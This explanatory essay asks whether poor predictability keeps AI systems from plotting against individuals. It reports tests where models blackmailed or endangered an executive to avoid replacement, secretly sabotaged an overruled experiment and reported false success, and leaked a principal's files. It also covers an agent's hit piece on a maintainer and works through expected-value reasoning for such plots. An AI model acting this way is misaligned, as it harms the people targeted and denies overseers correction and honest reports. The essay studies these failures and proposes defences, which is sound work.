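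Better models have smaller errors, but a more capable system can also compare more plans. Suppose a new system's errors had a standard deviation of 1.5 instead of 2, and it compared a million actions instead of 100. The action it rated highest would have an estimated value of 8.8 and a real value of 2.7. This would be a better result than the old system's, but without a correction the overestimate would be 6.1 instead of 4.5.

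Without waiting for outcomes, the system could train several models and treat disagreement between them about a plan as a warning sign. It could also avoid plans unlike anything in its data. *Dream-MPC* suggests that using several models can reduce the exploitation of model errors, but *Learning Dynamics Models for Model Predictive Agents* found that using several models was not enough to prevent it. Models trained on the same kind of records may agree because they share a mistake.

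The correction would therefore need evidence from outside the models, namely scored results from earlier plans that the system had selected. Those results would have to cover the same kind of action, include fair comparisons, and come from groups that might have learned to expect that action. High scores on questions about the news could not replace this evidence, because those questions do not test the effects of the system's own actions and were not selected for having the most favourable forecasts. Without such evidence, the system could still be confident about some direct effects, such as a dismissed engineer no longer answering her colleagues' questions. But a proper correction would move its forecast of the cascade that was supposed to follow most of the way back to the base rate for similar actions, and that rate is unknown.

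## Whether poor predictability makes AI systems less dangerous

An AI system that knew how weak its forecasts were might decide not to target individuals. Suppose a system aims to stay in use at a company whose director plans to replace it. It could try to discredit her, hoping that her deputy would take over and cancel the plan, or it could improve its work and argue its case. A well-calibrated system would recognize that the plot succeeds only if several events all go as hoped, and would choose the option with better odds. If so, a more capable system might be less likely to try such plots, because it would better understand the limits of its forecasts.

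AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, developed a version of this argument from chaos theory. Its *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) describes a story people sometimes tell about a superintelligence, in which a confined AI says something that makes a listener use a slightly different tone of voice with the next person he meets, and the events that follow end with machines able to kill everyone. AI Impacts replies that no intelligence could plan this, because the chain of events would at some point depend on something chaotic.

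In a chaotic system, small uncertainties grow exponentially. Heninger (2023), in *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball*, calculated that uncertainty about a pinball's position grows about fivefold each time the ball hits a disk. After 12 bounces it has grown by a factor of

5¹² ≈ 244 million

which turns the width of an atom into about 2.4 centimetres, roughly the size of a disk. Better measurement helps surprisingly little. A player who knew the ball's position to a thousandth of a millimetre would lose track of it after about six bounces, and measuring 10,000 times more precisely would gain only about six more.

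Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, think some human behaviour is probably unpredictable in the same way as the weather, which might make people harder to manipulate. Beyond about ten days, a detailed weather simulation does worse than the historical average for the place and season. AI Impacts adds that if nobody can emulate a particular brain, a planner can't test thousands of messages on a copy of an official and send the one that works.

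The evidence on whether brains are chaotic is incomplete. Single neurons and small networks can behave chaotically or regularly, and in recordings of the whole brain it is hard to tell chaos from noise. Much of what people do is easy to predict anyway. But the case for restraint doesn't depend on chaos, because hidden ties between people, adaptation and a planner's tendency to choose plans it has overrated would make cascades hard to forecast even if every neuron behaved regularly.

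### Controlling without predicting

Critics replied that a planner can control a system without predicting it far ahead. In the online discussion of *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, they noted that expert players catch the ball on a flipper, aim it at a reliable ramp and catch it again. Some can reportedly keep a ball in play for days. Heninger had described this strategy himself, but concluded that chaos limits a player's skill. The critics thought the example showed that skilled players avoid the chaotic parts of the board, and they added that somebody who badly needed a high score would tamper with the machine.

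*Chaos Alone Is No Bar to Superintelligence* objects that if chaos prevented effective planning, people couldn't plan effectively either, yet they build companies and win wars. To show that a superintelligence could do little better than people, one would have to show that people have already found nearly all the useful regularities in the world. Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman claim that intelligence helps less with long-term goals, so people assisted by narrow AI could compete with a superintelligence. They cite Swedish data in which doctors and lawyers had higher cognitive abilities than mayors and chief executives. AI Impacts discusses their claim and thinks extra intelligence may bring smaller gains in chaotic settings, but it doubts that the gains are small enough for people to keep up.

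The replies are convincing about superintelligence in general, but they apply much more to some plans for targeting individuals than to others. Control without prediction needs feedback and a chance to correct mistakes. A system that talks to an official every day can see how she reacts and change its approach, but it can't undo a dismissal or a death. In the discussion of *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, one commenter noted that other people are also trying to influence events, and can undo a small push if they react quickly. Another suggested that if an AI's influence needs constant renewal, a person might escape it by losing contact for a while.

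Poor predictability probably rules out the subtlest plots, in which one remark sets off a long chain of events that nobody notices. But an AI planner that gives up on such a plot may choose a more direct one, which could be worse for the person targeted.

### When low odds do not deter

Low odds are not enough to put off a planner if the prize is large. If a plan has a 10% chance of gaining 100 and costs 5, its expected value is

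0.10 × 100 − 5 = 5

A planner that counts nothing else, not even the harm to the person, would act at any probability of success above 5%. The plan against Maria's office has five links, and each would need to hold only 55% of the time, since 0.55⁵ is about 5%. Having a better option, such as arguing its case openly, may not stop a system either, because it could do that and carry out the plot as well.

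The calculation also assumes that the planner's estimate of its odds is correct. If the true chance is 3%, the expected value is −2, but a planner that estimates 10% will still act. Calibration would prevent that mistake, but it would not change the decision of a planner whose 10% estimate was correct.

The consequences of failure may matter more than the odds. If the system loses a further 6 when an attempt fails, for example because people discover it and restrict the system, a 90% chance of failure lowers the expected value from 5 to 5 − 0.9 × 6 = −0.4. But this deters only a system with something to lose, and one that expects to be shut down tomorrow may think that failure would leave it no worse off.

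Some goals don't require a cascade. If the goal is one person's approval, only the first two links matter: choosing the right person and getting that person to agree. If each link has an 80% chance of holding, the chance of success is 64%, compared with 33% when all five must hold. The weak results for digital twins showed that a single person's decision is still hard to forecast, but a system that can approach many people may not need to predict who will agree. If any one of 50 officials could grant a request, and each had an independent 5% chance of agreeing, the chance that at least one would agree is 92%.

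It is also easier to cause disruption than to bring about a particular result. Suppose a group that loses a member has a 60% chance of carrying on as before, and nine other outcomes share the remaining 40% equally. A planner who wants one of the nine has about a 4% chance of getting it, while a planner who would accept any of them has a 40% chance. Venezuela's government kept working without Maduro, so disruption isn't guaranteed, but the Mexican studies suggest that an attacker who wanted only disorder would have had a much easier task than one who wanted a particular successor.

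The harm to the targeted person hardly depends on whether the forecast is right. Maria loses her job whether or not the client leaves. If a plan works 10% of the time, planners who use it repeatedly will harm ten people, on average, for each success. Poor predictability therefore increases the number of people harmed per success.

### How AI systems have acted in tests

The restraint argument assumes that an AI system decides by estimating its chances. Tests suggest that some systems act against people for other reasons.

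In June 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published tests of what it called agentic misalignment, meaning harmful actions that an AI agent chooses in pursuit of its own aims. In the best-known scenario, a model working for a fictional company learns that the company is about to replace it and finds emails showing that the executive responsible is having an affair. According to VentureBeat, leading models from several companies blackmailed the executive in 65% to 96% of runs when they faced both replacement and a conflict with their assigned goal. Fortune (2025) reported that in a more extreme version, most models took an action that would have led to the executive's death.

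Anthropic described the lethal scenario as "extremely contrived" and did not expect anyone to set up current models that way. The blackmail scenario is also artificial, because it gives the model a strong motive and an obvious, harmful way to act on it. The rates therefore measure how often models took an opportunity they were given, not how often they would look for one. The executive was fictional, so the tests can't show whether the threats would have worked.

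In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) say they think earlier Claude models behaved like this because they treated the prompt as the beginning of a dramatic story and fell back on what they had learned from fiction about how AIs behave. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. The name doesn't affect whether a plan will succeed, so a difference in forecasts probably doesn't explain the result. Better calibration might do little to restrain a system that is acting out a story.

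Newer models do much better on these tests. The Jerusalem Post reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in testing, although Anthropic still treats the problem as unsolved. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) repeated two of the 2025 scenarios with models from several companies. All the models refused to pass confidential files to a competitor. In the blackmail scenario, some answers hit the length limit while the model still seemed to be refusing. The paper concludes that a real test would need harder and less public scenarios, presumably because newer models may have learned about the published ones.

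Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, looked for new kinds of failure. In one scenario, a model was working on an experiment at a fictional AI laboratory, and the project lead had overruled its ethical objections. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and hid this from the team in 11 of them. Of the other 11 models, only one hid an unauthorised action, and only in a single run, though most sometimes intervened openly.

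In one run, Gemini considered stopping the experiment openly but expected its colleagues to restart it. It instead sabotaged the experiment in secret and reported success, then confessed when the project lead asked direct questions about the work. Gemini's forecast about its colleagues was easy and looked only one step ahead. It didn't need to foresee a cascade, so poor long-range prediction would not have stopped it.

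In another scenario, a founder was hiding from investors a payment to himself. In one run, GPT-5.5 helped him send a misleading notice, then found stronger evidence of fraud. It passed information from his files to a lawyer, and it warned the investors after he had told it to stop. The model had decided on its own to act against the person it was working for, though many people would approve of the warning.

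These numbers don't measure how often models misbehave in ordinary use, because Lynch and colleagues searched for scenarios that produced failures and refined some of them using particular models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro. With only 20 runs per model, Gemini's true rate of hidden sabotage in this scenario could be from about 34% to 74%, and a model that never hid sabotage in its 20 runs could still have a true rate as high as 16%. Gemini wrote in 12 of its runs that it might be in a test. It hid its sabotage in seven of those 12 runs and in four of the other eight, but this difference is too small to show whether suspecting a test affected its behaviour.

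### An attack on a software maintainer

On 10 February 2026, an AI agent using the name MJ Rathbun submitted code to Matplotlib, a widely used charting program. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the submission because the project reserves some beginners' tasks for people, according to NDTV's *AI Bot Tries to Publicly Shame Developer After Its Code Gets Rejected*. Willison (2026) reported at the time that the agent replied with a link to a post it had published about him. The post accused Shambaugh of bias and "gatekeeping", and he disputed some of its claims, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373* (2026).

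It isn't certain that the agent acted on its own. Its anonymous operator later said they had neither ordered the post nor read it beforehand. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh (2026) put the chance that the agent wrote the post without direction at 75%, that the operator directed or approved it at 20%, and that a person was pretending to be an AI at 5%. One piece of evidence is that the agent published the post eight hours into 59 hours of continuous activity.

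The attack did not get the code accepted. In a follow-up post, reproduced in the AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), Shambaugh wrote that after further discussion, the maintainers decided the improvement was too fragile and not worth the effort, and that they wouldn't have accepted it from a person either. The agent later apologised, and its activity on the software site stopped after Shambaugh asked the operator to shut it down. A later article from the Casualty Actuarial Society describes him as a volunteer maintainer, so the attack does not seem to have driven him away.

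The post did persuade some readers. Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw took the agent's side, mostly where people had linked directly to its post. The news site Ars Technica also covered the story using quotations that an AI tool had invented and attributed to Shambaugh, and then had to retract the article. Nobody seems to have planned this knock-on effect, and it didn't help get the agent's code accepted.

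A careful planner would have seen that shaming one volunteer was unlikely to change a project's policy. The agent published the post anyway, and there is no public record of what it expected to achieve. Its instructions, which the operator later released, told it to have strong opinions and not to "stand down" when it was right. Those instructions may explain the post better than any estimate of whether it would work. Shambaugh spent hours that day writing a rebuttal, and he thought he was unusually well prepared because he already understood such agents. Other targets might suffer more from an attack that was just as unlikely to change a policy.

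### Limits that do not depend on forecasts

A system can weigh harm to a person against a plan's expected benefits, or it can rule out harmful plans before comparing the others. If it weighs the harm, its decision depends on its forecast. Suppose it counts the harm as 50. The plan with a 10% chance and a direct cost of 5 then becomes worthwhile once the prize exceeds 550. If the system overestimates its chance of success, it will accept the plan for a smaller prize. Ruling out harmful plans first prevents this error, because the system rejects them whatever it thinks they would achieve.

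Poor predictability does little by itself to restrain an AI system, but it is a good reason to adopt firm rules against plans that harm one person to change a group. If such plans rarely produce the intended result, and the most promising ones are probably overrated, then forbidding them prevents little good. This weakens the usual objection to a firm rule, which is that it sometimes forbids an action that would have done a lot of good.

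To follow these limits, a system must predict some effects of its actions, but mostly direct ones. It doesn't have to forecast a cascade to know that a threat will frighten the person who receives it. Defining harm is harder. An honest bad review can hurt someone's career, and a rule against all harm would have stopped GPT-5.5 from warning the investors. A workable rule might forbid particular actions, such as threats, deception and the release of private information, while allowing a system to refuse a task or report a concern through channels its developer has approved.

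Training can make models more likely to respect such limits, according to experiments by Kutasov and colleagues. When they trained Claude Sonnet 4 on examples of an AI declining temptations similar to those in the tests, its rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained the AI's values, the rate fell to about 3%. A much smaller set of conversations, in which the AI advised people about their ethical dilemmas, worked equally well. None of this training depended on teaching the model that harmful plans usually fail.

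But low rates of misbehaviour in tests don't guarantee good behaviour elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had trained on scenarios like those in the tests and almost never blackmailed anyone when tested, yet it misbehaved more often than later models in unfamiliar situations. MJ Rathbun's instructions also included a rule against being unpleasant to people, but the agent still wrote the attack. Developers therefore need controls outside the model, such as requiring a person to approve anything an agent publishes about a named individual. Shambaugh wants laws that make agents identifiable and their operators liable, which would give operators more reason to prevent failures even if the agents themselves have nothing to lose.

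### Institutions that do not hinge on one person

Matplotlib had some protection because its decision didn't depend on Shambaugh alone. The project had a written policy, and other maintainers took part in the discussion. Even if the attack had frightened him into accepting the code, a colleague could have objected.

Adding people to a decision can also create new weaknesses. Suppose pressure has a 30% chance of working on each official, independently of the others, and that all of them would otherwise decide against the planner. The table shows the planner's chance of success if it pressures everyone involved.

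| Who decides | Chance of forcing an approval | Chance of blocking one |
|---|---|---|
| One official | 30% | 30% |
| Three officials, who must all agree | 3% | 66% |
| A majority of three officials | 22% | 22% |

If all three people must consent, a planner would find it very hard to force an approval, but it would have three people it could target to block one. A majority vote gives some protection against both. The right choice depends on which mistake would be worse. Decisions to release a dangerous product need stronger protection against forced approval, while shutting down a dangerous system should not require everyone to agree.

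The benefit shrinks if all three officials are vulnerable to the same pressure. An AI system can also write to three people as easily as to one, so spreading a decision more widely may expose more people to attack. Officials need a safe way to report threats, and deputies who can step in if an official has to withdraw. These arrangements also give a planner less reason to target anyone, because replacing one person changes less.

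### Forecasts about individuals

An official who trusts an AI forecast about someone can also harm that person. For example, a company might use an AI system to predict which of its 1,000 employees will leak secrets. Suppose ten of them will, and the system flags nine of those ten along with 5% of the other 990, which is about 50 people. Only about 15% of the people it flags are future leakers. If the company dismisses all 59, it will probably never discover that most of them would not have leaked anything, because none of them will have another chance to do so.

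An official who receives a forecast that removing someone would solve a problem should ask how often the same system's forecasts about similar removals have come true, and what would probably happen if the person stayed. The official should also separate the direct effect of the removal, which may be fairly certain, from the changes it is expected to cause in other people's behaviour. If the case for acting depends on those changes, a detailed account of how they will happen should not make the official more confident, because each added detail must also turn out to be right.

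The system's own goals may also influence its forecasts. A commenter on *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* observed that even an AI that only answers questions can influence events by choosing answers that lead people to further its goals. For example, a system whose goals would be served by removing a critical auditor could forecast trouble if she stayed, so that her manager would dismiss her. Before acting, officials should therefore get a second assessment from people who don't rely on that system and let the person concerned respond.
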